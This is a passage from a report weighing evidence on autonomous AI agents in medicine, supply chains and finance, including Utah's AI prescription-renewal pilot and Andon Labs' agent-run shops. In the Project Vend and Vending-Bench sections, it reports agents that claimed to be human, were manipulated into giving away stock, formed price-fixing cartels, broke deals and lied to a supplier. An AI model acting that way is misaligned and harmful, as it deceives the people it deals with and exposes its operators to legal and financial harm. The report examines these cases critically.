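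A later experiment, closer to clinical practice, gave 86 intensive-care doctors written cases and found that the AI's suggestions influenced their prescriptions. This finding matters for judging human oversight, but an experiment with written cases can't show whether the suggestions help patients.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a learned rule for insulin doses on 16 hospital patients under doctors' supervision. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial had no comparison group, and people with diabetes often improve in hospital because staff control their meals and watch them closely, so it is better evidence that the rule can be used in a hospital than that it helps patients.

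### Advice that clinicians can ignore

Hospital command centres resemble the systems vendors sell to factories and warehouses. Software pulls together data on beds, waiting patients and overdue tests, and staff in a control room decide what to do. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) compared trends in patient safety at Bradford Royal Infirmary in England before and after it opened a centre, and against a similar hospital without one. It found no conclusive evidence that the centre helped or harmed patients. The pandemic began soon after the opening and disrupted hospital work so much that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, better information about delays frees beds only if someone can act on it.

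The Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health tested AI Consult, a tool that advised clinicians about individual patients. It used an OpenAI language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. The clinician decided whether to change anything. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics by clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

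These are relative reductions, and they measure the quality of documented decisions. The study did not find a statistically significant difference in whether patients said they felt better afterwards, so the benefit to health is unproven. That result is unsurprising in primary care, where most people with a cough recover whatever the clinician decides, and it doesn't show that the tool was useless. OpenAI supplied the model and helped write the study, so a trial by an independent group would provide stronger evidence than a larger one by the same team.

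Penda installed the software and also coached clinicians to respond to its warnings, which supports the proponents' claim that preparation matters. The result therefore reflects both the tool and the coaching, and a clinic that bought only the tool might see a smaller effect.

### Adjusting insulin without a doctor's approval each time

People with type 2 diabetes who start long-acting insulin need to raise the dose gradually until their morning glucose is on target. This process, called titration, often stalls because patients have to wait for an appointment before each change. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), patients reported their glucose and insulin use to a smart speaker, and its software told them what dose to take, following a protocol that their doctor had chosen.

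The researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to the speaker or to usual care and followed them for eight weeks.

| | Voice agent (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached their glucose target | 13 | 4 |
| Change in average fasting glucose | −45.9 mg/dL | +23.0 mg/dL |
| Insulin adherence | 83% | 50% |

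These differences are striking for such a small trial. Software gave patients dosing instructions without waiting for a doctor to approve each one, and their glucose fell. Proponents' argument about delay would lead us to expect this result, since the speaker removed a wait and did not need to make better dosing decisions than a doctor.

The adherence figures suggest a second explanation, though, because a device that asks about insulin every day also reminds patients to take it. A third group that got daily reminders but no dose changes would have shown how much the titration added. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the device helps prevent heart attacks and blindness, which is the purpose of controlling glucose, and 16 patients are too few to reveal rare but dangerous episodes of low blood glucose.

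Automated insulin pumps adjust insulin by themselves every few minutes, too often for a doctor to approve each change. In a six-month randomised trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested a pump that used readings from a glucose sensor. Patients using it went from spending 61% of the day in the healthy glucose range to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%.

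This success depends on features that few clinical pathways share. The sensor measures almost exactly what the doctor wants to control, a dose takes effect within hours, and the patient can correct low blood sugar by eating sugar. An agent that renews a blood thinner gets no signal for months, and the first one may be a stroke. Good results with insulin are therefore a reason to look for other tasks with fast, accurate feedback, but they only weakly support giving an agent control of a pathway that lacks it.

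### How Utah's pilot renews a prescription

Utah's prescription pilot delegates a larger clinical decision, because the software has to judge whether a treatment should continue at all. The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle.
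2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records medicines dispensed to patients. If it finds a newer dose or schedule, it escalates the request.
3. The AI interviews the patient about the condition, how well the drug works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests due.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician.
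5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician.

The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or alter a treatment plan. The list of about 190 medicines excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list also excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, and argues that the AI therefore doesn't need every patient's full medical record.

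That argument looks weak because the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and doctors use blood tests to manage both. The memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin. It also concedes that a dispensing record and one AI interview don't reliably capture the changes that matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

The state fairly replies that ordinary renewals are not much better informed. Clinicians covering for colleagues often approve queues of requests after a brief look, and a Utah pharmacist may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, but not refuse those who decline.

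After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to particular drugs, the memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and similar medicines. It kept the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, with more checks. The AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery, and would send the request to a physician if the patient answered yes to any of these. The first fill would cover only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician by about day 90. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, the clinic would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

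A self-optimising pathway might be expected to discover these changes, but people made them by reading the drug list and thinking about what could go wrong. The danger of flecainide would have appeared in the data only after someone had been hurt.

### Which 250 cases?

The contract reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's role under the contract |
|---|---|---|
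| One | First 250 | Reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| Three | Everyone else | Reviews 5–10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of these thresholds differ. The contract counts the first 250 patients across the whole service, whereas Becker's Hospital Review reported a count of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The list has at least nine classes, so the Becker's version would require at least 2,250 reviews before the AI acted alone in all of them. The office can amend the plan in writing, so it may have agreed to this stricter rule separately. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in Phase Two, whereas the contract requires review of every decision.

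The difference matters because, as calculated earlier, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2% even if 250 reviews find no errors. The limit is higher for the contract's version, because the worst error is usually a renewal that should not have happened, and the AI escalates over a quarter of requests instead of recommending renewal. If each of 250 patients makes one request, physicians see only about 180 recommended renewals, and the limit rises to about 1.7%.

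If one renewal in 500 would cause serious harm, physicians would have a 61% chance of seeing no such case among 250 renewals, but only an 8% chance among 1,250. Phase Two could therefore add a lot of information, provided that physicians review every renewal. But in that phase a physician may find a mistake after the patient has taken the tablets.

Pooling drugs is also a problem because 250 patients, spread evenly across the list, would give fewer than two per drug. Counting by class helps less than it seems to. The contract puts flecainide in the same cardiovascular class as amlodipine, a common blood-pressure tablet, so the class could pass its test almost entirely on results from amlodipine. Setting separate thresholds for the drugs most likely to cause harm would take longer but be much more informative.

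Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One seven months after it began. Physicians had therefore approved the renewals up to then, although headlines announced that AI was prescribing alone. Under the contract, either fewer than 250 patients had gone through the system or the state was not yet satisfied. The Utah Department of Commerce had told the licensing board in April that the pilot would have to demonstrate consistent safety before leaving Phase One, so reaching 250 patients was necessary but not sufficient.

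### What the reviewers agreed with

The state published results for the first five months in May. Converted from the percentages that TechTarget reports, they look like this:

| Out of 100 requests | |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72 |
| Reviewer agreed | about 66 |
| Reviewer wanted more information | about 6 |
| AI escalated | 28 |
| Reviewer agreed | about 19 |
| Reviewer thought it overcautious | about 9 |

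Physicians and the AI therefore agreed on about 85 requests in 100. Doctronic's better-known figure of 99.2% measures agreement on treatment plans, a different task, in a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations. In that study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases.

A second physician reviewed the renewals on which the first had wanted more information. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, up from 91% after the first review. The figure would have risen somewhat even if no more than 91% of the renewals were actually appropriate, because the second physician could only overturn objections. Nobody appears to have reviewed the approvals a second time, which might have overturned some of them.

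The second physicians, however, objected to about a third of the disputed cases. They would have objected to only about 9% if the first physicians' objections had been random. Some of the disputed cases therefore probably did lack something a careful doctor would want, perhaps two in every 100 requests, though that doesn't mean two patients in 100 would have come to harm.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state prepared for its licensing board, describes reviewers as agreeing with the AI as often as with each other. This is a reasonable standard for a task on which doctors differ, since no system could agree with all of them. But equal rates of disagreement can hide very different mistakes. Two doctors may disagree over whether a routine test is slightly overdue, while an AI may miss a dangerous drug interaction. Doctronic graded the disagreements by risk, and none of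 those reported in about the first three months rated higher than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which should help with bias. But the reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, and a new reviewer working from the same transcripts would also miss anything the interview missed. If a patient has developed a stomach ulcer and the interview doesn't bring it up, the AI and the reviewer will make the same mistake. To find such errors, someone would have to interview a sample of patients independently or compare the history the AI took with their full medical records.

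### Agreement is not health

These percentages don't measure whether patients took their tablets, had better blood pressure or stayed out of hospital. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page that it had seen no serious safety incidents but also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures to later phases. It did have anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

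"No serious incidents reported" is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the reports come from Doctronic and the public, who may miss some harms. A patient who bleeds three weeks after a prescription renewal may go to an emergency department where nobody knows that AI was involved, and the patient may not link the bleeding to the renewal.

Faster prescription renewals could help some patients, but the benefit hasn't been measured. The state's memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States associated with people not taking their medicines. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, but his examples include being unable to afford the drug, which a faster renewal wouldn't fix. Nor would it help people who skip tablets because of side effects. Patients who find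 an online renewal service may also be unusually organised, and the memorandum acknowledges that an unknown bias in who chooses to use the pilot makes its safety and effectiveness hard to judge.

A randomised trial would deal with this. The state could randomly send half of all applicants to the AI and half to a clinic that renews prescriptions in the usual way. It could then compare the two groups' days without medicine, blood pressure and hospital visits, including patients who did not finish the AI interview.

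The size of the trial depends on which outcome it has to measure. If blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, about 400 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3 mmHg difference. If serious harm affects 1% of patients under usual care, detecting a rise to 1.5% would take about 7,700 in each group. A pilot the size of Utah's could therefore show fairly soon whether people get their medicine and control their blood pressure, but showing that rare harms have not increased would take a much larger programme or pooled data from several states.

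Utah is expanding before it has such evidence. Utah Department of Commerce documents describe a second renewal pilot, run by Legion for psychiatric drugs, which also begins with physician checks on the first 250 requests. It escalates any patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking, mania or pregnancy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the programme also included pilots by Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals. More pilots could produce more evidence, and hospital involvement would make it easier to trace what happens to patients. But the additional pilots may add little evidence about whether patients benefit if each mainly reports how often its own physicians agree with its own software.

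### When the software retunes itself

The contract also provides for "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols", along with regular updates to guidelines and safety settings. This is the part of the pilot closest to a self-optimising pathway, and its value depends on which results prompt the changes.

The contract's named benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission to the pharmacy, requests for a human, patient satisfaction and time to renewal. None of these measures health, and most improve when the AI approves more requests. Doctronic must also report any adverse outcome it learns of, and the contract calls for an annual review of clinical outcomes. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the state intends to track adherence and safety as well.

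Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing which escalations were overcautious. If it loosened the threshold so that all nine overcautious escalations and two of the 19 appropriate ones became renewals, renewals would rise from 72 to 83 in every 100 requests. Physicians would agree with 75 of those, so the agreement rate would fall only slightly, from about 91% to 90%. Patients would wait less and probably be happier. Every benchmark would look about the same or better, but two more patients in 100 would receive a prescription that a doctor would have held back.

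The clinic would see the change if it counted missed escalations separately and set a limit on them before adjusting the threshold. If it also reran past requests at the new threshold, as it would after changing models, a physician would need to read only the 11 in every 100 that switch from escalation to renewal.

Replaying old requests can only show that doctors would accept the new version's decisions. A health system could learn whether a change helps patients by introducing it at randomly chosen clinics, keeping the old version at the others, and comparing health outcomes before extending it. This works for a pathway that changes once or twice a year, but not for one that changes every week.

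## Can agents run a supply chain?

Supply chains look like an easier place for agents than clinics, because a bad stock order usually shows up within days or weeks and rarely hurts anyone. Some large retailers already let software decide how much to reorder, but that software is a narrow optimiser, a program that only turns sales data into an order quantity. Unlike these programs, language-model agents can read a supplier's email or look for a substitute product, so a good result from Amazon's ordering software is weak evidence that a language-model agent could run a purchasing department. Vendors now sell language-model agents to run whole operations, but the evidence for them comes mostly from games, simulations and a few small shops.

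### How Amazon's software learned to order

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained a neural network to decide how many units of each product Amazon should order each week. The network learned by replaying the past:

1. The researchers filled the gaps in the record of demand. Sales records understate demand whenever a product runs out. To estimate the missing part, they multiplied the number of page views a product got while out of stock by the usual share of views that lead to a purchase. If 5% of views normally end in a sale and a sold-out kettle got 100 views, they would add five kettles to the recorded sales.
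2. Software replayed each week with the network choosing the orders. It added deliveries to the stock, subtracted demand, and counted the cash: price × min(demand, stock) − unit cost × units ordered.
3. The software calculated how a slightly larger or smaller order in each week would have changed the total, and adjusted the network in the direction that raised it.
4. The researchers tested the finished rule on later weeks, which the network had not seen.

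Researchers can test any ordering rule by replaying past demand, because an order changes little outside the warehouse. Customers would have wanted the same kettles, and competitors would have charged the same prices, however many Amazon had bought. The sepsis records can't be replayed this way because each dose changed the patient.

In a replay of 19 later weeks, the network earned about 79% as much as an imaginary buyer who knew the future, compared with about 65% for the newsvendor rule. Amazon then tested the network on real orders for 26 weeks, randomly assigning 10,000 products either to the network or to its existing system, which used a newsvendor rule. The network's products had about 12% less inventory, give or take 6 percentage points, and the difference in revenue was too small to distinguish from chance. This is much better evidence than Takeda's percentages because the products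 were assigned at random.

Madeka and colleagues give no margin of error for revenue, so the test may have missed a small loss. In their simulator, suppliers always deliver the full quantity. They warn that a rule that always buys more could do better in reality than in the simulator because it would have spare stock when a supplier fell short. The assumption that orders change nothing outside the warehouse also becomes less realistic as the network controls more orders. If a company as large as Amazon suddenly doubled its orders for face masks, suppliers would probably take longer to deliver and might raise their prices.

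### JD.com, Alibaba and Walmart

*A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, by Qi, Shi and colleagues, describes a different method, which the Chinese retailer JD.com tested. The researchers worked out with hindsight what the best past orders would have been, then trained a neural network to recommend similar orders from the information available at the time. In a field experiment, holding, stock-out and total inventory costs were substantially lower with the network than under JD.com's usual practice.

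Madeka and colleagues object that learning from hindsight doesn't account for how uncertainty should change an order. In the earlier monthly pharmacy example, where demand averages 100 vials, the best order in hindsight is the number patients needed that month. A network trained to match those orders as closely as possible would buy about 100 vials, not the 133 that protect patients from a shortage. JD.com's lower stock-out costs suggest that its software avoided the worst of this problem, but a hospital would want to check for it before copying the method.

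The largest deployment is at Alibaba. According to *DeepStock* (2026), a learned ordering rule was restocking every product the company sells on its consumer platform by October 2025. The designers steered the rule towards a *base-stock* policy, in which each order brings stock, including goods already on the way, up to a target level. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that learned rules without such guidance can produce orders that are hard to interpret. A pharmacist can check a target of 193 vials against experience more easily than a bare instruction to order 61.

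The survey also describes tests on classic inventory problems in which learned rules needed extensive tuning to match good formulas and often performed worse than specialised ones. A single hospital has far less data than Alibaba and fewer people to tune the software, so the ordinary reorder formula may serve it better.

Bargaining with suppliers is another narrow task that software can take on. Walmart, for example, has used chat software to negotiate with some of its suppliers. A fair test of how well the software bargains would randomly assign similar contracts to it or to human buyers, then compare prices, payment terms and late deliveries over the following year. A high share of signed agreements would not be enough evidence, because suppliers also sign quickly when the buyer offers generous terms.

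### Why orders swing more than demand

An ordering rule that suits one company can cause problems for its suppliers. In the *bullwhip effect*, swings in orders grow at each step away from the customer.

Suppose a pharmacy forecasts daily use by averaging the last *p* days. Each day it orders enough to bring its stock, including vials on the way, up to *L* days of forecast use plus a fixed reserve, where *L* is the delivery time. Each order then replaces what the wards used that day and adds any change in the target:

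order = today's use + L × (change in forecast)

When today's use enters the average, the oldest day drops out, so the forecast changes by the difference between those two days divided by *p*. Substituting this gives

order = (1 + L/p) × today's use − (L/p) × use on the day that dropped out

If use on one day doesn't affect use on another, the variance of orders divided by the variance of use is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

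David Simchi-Levi, who studies supply chains at MIT, published this formula with three colleagues in 2000. The formula gives a minimum, because a reserve that also moves with recent use makes orders swing more. With a two-day delivery and a five-day average, the result is 2.12. If the standard deviation of daily use is 10 vials, that of daily orders is about 14.6. This happens even when the arithmetic is correct, because the rule treats part of every random fluctuation as a lasting change in demand.

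If a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each apply the same rule to the orders they receive, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 2.12⁴ (about 20) times the variance of the pharmacy's use. If all four could see what the wards use and forecast from that, the multiple would fall to about nine, so sharing data reduces the bullwhip effect but doesn't remove it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts a similar result with people, a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue in which shared inventory data eased the effect without eliminating it.

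Averaging over 20 days instead of five would cut the pharmacy's multiple from 2.12 to 1.22, but the pharmacy would then be slow to notice a real increase in infections. A self-optimising agent that learned to react faster to recent sales might save its own company money while creating problems for every supplier behind it.

### Language models play the beer game

Business schools have taught the bullwhip effect since the 1960s with the *beer game*. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, each player decides only how much to order, and pays for unsold beer and unfilled orders. Deliveries typically take two weeks. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. When they run short, many players forget about the beer already on its way and order too much.

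*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the players with language-model agents and stated that the latest models "can now autonomously manage supply chains". The same group's more cautious 2026 paper, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, ran the same 25-week game 30 times for each set-up and measured how much the total cost varied. The table gives the standard deviation of the total cost as a percentage of its average.

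| Agents | Average cost | Variation between runs | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after retraining | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The human comparison comes from more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 classes. With no extra help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, had costs 77% lower. These percentages imply two different averages for the students, about 5,900 and 6,900, so the exact margin is uncertain. GPT-5 mini beat the students on average under either figure, but the worst of its 30 runs cost far more than a typical student game, and a company that runs its supply chain only once could get a result that bad.

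Older models did much worse, with roughly twice the students' costs, and two models broke the game's ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. An experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 also went badly. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, a blog post by the company happily.ai, reports that its agents ran up 2.6 times the costs of human teams over 32 weeks, and that the factory's worst order was ten times real demand. The post describes a single run that gave each decision to a separate agent, so the design may explain the result more than the model does.

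### The same demand, different orders

The classic bullwhip effect starts with changes in demand, but language-model agents can produce swings without any. Long and colleagues held customer demand at four units every week and ran the game repeatedly. The agents' orders still differed from run to run, more so at the factory than at the retailer and more so later in the game. If *q* is an order and *D* is customer demand over time, a standard identity separates the two sources of variation:

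Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first term on the right is the variation caused by demand, and the second is the variation that remains when demand is fixed. Sharing data and smoothing forecasts mainly reduce the first. Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for the way run-to-run differences increase up the chain and over time.

The researchers tried asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer. This often removes random slips, but it didn't help here. If a model consistently fails to count beer already on its way, it may repeat the mistake all 100 times. The researchers conclude that the model lacked a stable ordering rule, which seems the best explanation.

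The steady-demand game also shows why students are a weak benchmark. If a one-line program ordered four units every week, its orders would never vary. Long and colleagues cite research finding that experienced managers do about as well as students in the beer game, but many companies already calculate such orders with software. Amazon compared its network with the system it was using. A company should likewise compare language-model agents with its current system before using them to place orders.

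### Shared data and central limits

Long and colleagues then added a central program that could see the whole chain and pass on selected data but made no decisions. When it sent every agent the current week's customer demand, costs fell for all the models, by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its swings cut costs by 69% for GPT-4o mini, an older model. But the more advanced models did worse with this extra data than with current demand alone, and data on stocks and deliveries often made the bullwhip effect worse.

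Another beer-game experiment, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), found that language-model agents coordinated better when they shared information openly. However, the agents planned too little for later weeks, and self-interested agents made the whole chain perform worse. Both experiments support some sharing between agents but differ on how much, so a company would have to test how much works for its own model.

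A budget cap was simpler and often worked better. It cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, mainly by stopping agents from ordering huge amounts after a shortage. The paper gives Qwen-3 4B's saving as 3% in one passage and 22% in another, and the table above uses 22%.

However, the researchers set the cap at twice the total customer demand, which a real company doesn't know in advance. If a hospital capped annual spending on an antibiotic at twice last year's level and an epidemic tripled demand, the cap would stop the agent from buying what patients need. The hospital could let the agent escalate to a human buyer when it nears the cap, if one is available to decide quickly. Long and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the limit is difficult.

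Retraining gave the best results. The researchers ran groups of simulated games, compared the costs, and adjusted the model to make the orders from lower-cost games more likely. They trained it on randomly generated demand, then tested it on the game's usual pattern, in which demand jumps from four to eight. A single model learned from all four positions, and each position then used its own copy.

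When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each position to reduce only its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. This is a serious problem for real supply chains, where the retailer and the factory usually belong to different companies. Each company may be willing to train an agent to reduce its own costs, but not to pool its records with the others.

### From a vending machine to a shop

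A beer-game agent only decides how much to order each week, while someone who runs a shop also chooses products, sets prices and deals with customers who want a discount. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether an agent could do this broader job in *Project Vend* with Andon Labs, a start-up that evaluates AI agents. In the first phase, a Claude agent ran a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

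IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that business improved in the second phase. By then, Anthropic and Andon Labs had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. If the added tools made the difference, a company might get most of the benefit without paying for the newest model.

Other machines failed in similar ways. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated one into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism describes an agent that started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A minimum price in the payment system and a list of permitted products would have prevented most of these failures, regardless of what anyone said to the agent.

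In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a payment card. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors, interviewed applicants and hired two sales assistants at $22 to $24 an hour. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on New York Times reporting, describes several kinds of error:

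- **Stock.** The agent kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, which ended up on sale in the shop.
- **Staffing.** Mistakes in the rota closed the shop for several days.
- **Memory.** The agent had trouble remembering its decisions and sticking to them.

The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The agent calculated that it needed to make about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day and one assistant working eight hours costs about $184, so $500 in sales would leave only about $66 to pay for goods. The estimate makes sense only if the $500 is what remains after paying for stock. In September, Slashdot summarised a local news site's visit to the shop under a headline that included "No Customers" and "Losing Money Fast".

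A human manager might also have lost money at that rent, and Andon Labs did not open a comparable shop with a human manager. People also kept part of the job, since Andon Labs legally employs the staff and handles personnel matters, such as their pay when Luna cancels a shift. The experiment therefore shows what kinds of mistakes agents make, but not how much worse agents are than people.

Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and control of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported brisk business after two weeks. That is too short a time to judge a café, especially one that people may visit because an AI runs it. To show that Mona can run it well, the café would need to keep its customers after the novelty wears off and publish its costs as well as its sales.

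### Higher scores and price cartels

Agents have done much better in simulated shops. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year. It has to manage stock, set prices and cope with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. The score is the average of five runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000. By late July, Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

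Those agents had no competitors in the simulated market. In a contest that month, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's contest result as $11,182, but that appears to be its solo score. A real shop has competitors, so the contest is probably the better guide to how an agent would do.

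The agents also began to coordinate prices. According to Vending Times, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in other simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs. Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier models but earned less.

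These results fit the earlier argument about objectives, because Vending-Bench scores only the final bank balance. An agent gains from a cartel and pays no fine, whereas a real company would face prosecutors and would have to buy from the same supplier again next year. A high score could come partly from conduct that would harm a real company. Before using such an agent to negotiate, a company should search its messages for false claims and price agreements, and count those separately from the savings.

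### What nobody has tested at company scale

Nobody appears to have given language-model agents control of purchasing, stock and transport across a large company and compared the results with a similar operation run the usual way. Amazon's trial had a proper comparison but tested only order quantities. Andon Market's agent had wide control, but only over one shop with two employees. A large company has thousands of suppliers, contracts with penalties, and departments with different priorities, and a mistake in one place can spread through all of them.

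The evidence so far favours dividing the work between ordering rules and agents. A hospital could use a tested ordering rule to set how many vials to buy, and a language-model agent to read suppliers' messages, chase late deliveries and suggest substitutes. The agent could change the delivery time used by the rule from four days to eight, but it could not set the quantity itself. This design would avoid most of the variation that Long and colleagues found. It would still need testing, because the rule would calculate the wrong quantity if the agent misread a supplier's message.

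Rare disruptions are harder to test. A 26-week trial has only about a 5% chance of including an event that happens once in ten years on average, such as the sudden closure of a main supplier. Adding products hardly helps, since a port closure or a pandemic affects thousands of them at once. Amazon's replay had 80,000 products, but its data ended in August 2019, a few months before the Covid-19 pandemic.

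Replaying an old crisis wouldn't be enough either, because orders do change the outside world during a shortage. Suppose a supplier can fill only half of every order. A hospital that needs 100 vials learns to order 200. If every hospital does the same, the supplier's orders double but nobody gets any more medicine. When production recovers, each hospital receives 200 vials and may stop ordering for weeks. Human buyers already over-order in shortages, but agents could do it faster, and agents built on the same model might all do it at once, as trading programs can.

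A company can still learn something before a real crisis by simulating a shortage in which several agents compete for the same supplies and face failures that were not in their training. It could also hold a drill in which a main supplier appears to close overnight, with the agents blocked from placing real orders. The company would see whether the agents kept trying to order from the closed supplier, tried to buy far too much elsewhere, or escalated the problem while a buyer still had time to act.

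## Can agents run financial operations without destabilising markets?

In a medicine shortage, agents that all over-order can disrupt supplies for months. In financial markets, agents that all sell the same shares can cause a crash within minutes, even if each one stays within its firm's policy. Few firms run that risk yet, because most agents in finance still advise people or do office work.

### How far agents act alone

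The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026, is a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. Of the 196 respondents, 105 answered the full questionnaire, including the questions about agents. The table gives proportions of those 105 firms, as reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

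| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. If agents that follow preset rules don't ask before each action, between 46% and 70% of the firms have at least one agent that acts without approval, far more than the 2% in the headlines. These are shares of firms, not of agents or money, so a bank whose agent files documents counts as much as one whose agent moves millions. No more than 9% of firms, or about nine of them, expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

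The survey also found that 86% of respondents used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Part of that rise may reflect a change in who answered. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys. The results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

Surveys elsewhere also show agents mostly in the back office. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the five most common uses of AI were back-office functions, led by process automation, which 79% of firms were at least piloting. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of what appears to be the same survey, reports that about 21% of firms had moved agents beyond a pilot. Hong Kong's securities regulator found agents in use at 30% of firms and in pilots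 at another 25%, including for some trading-related work, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*.

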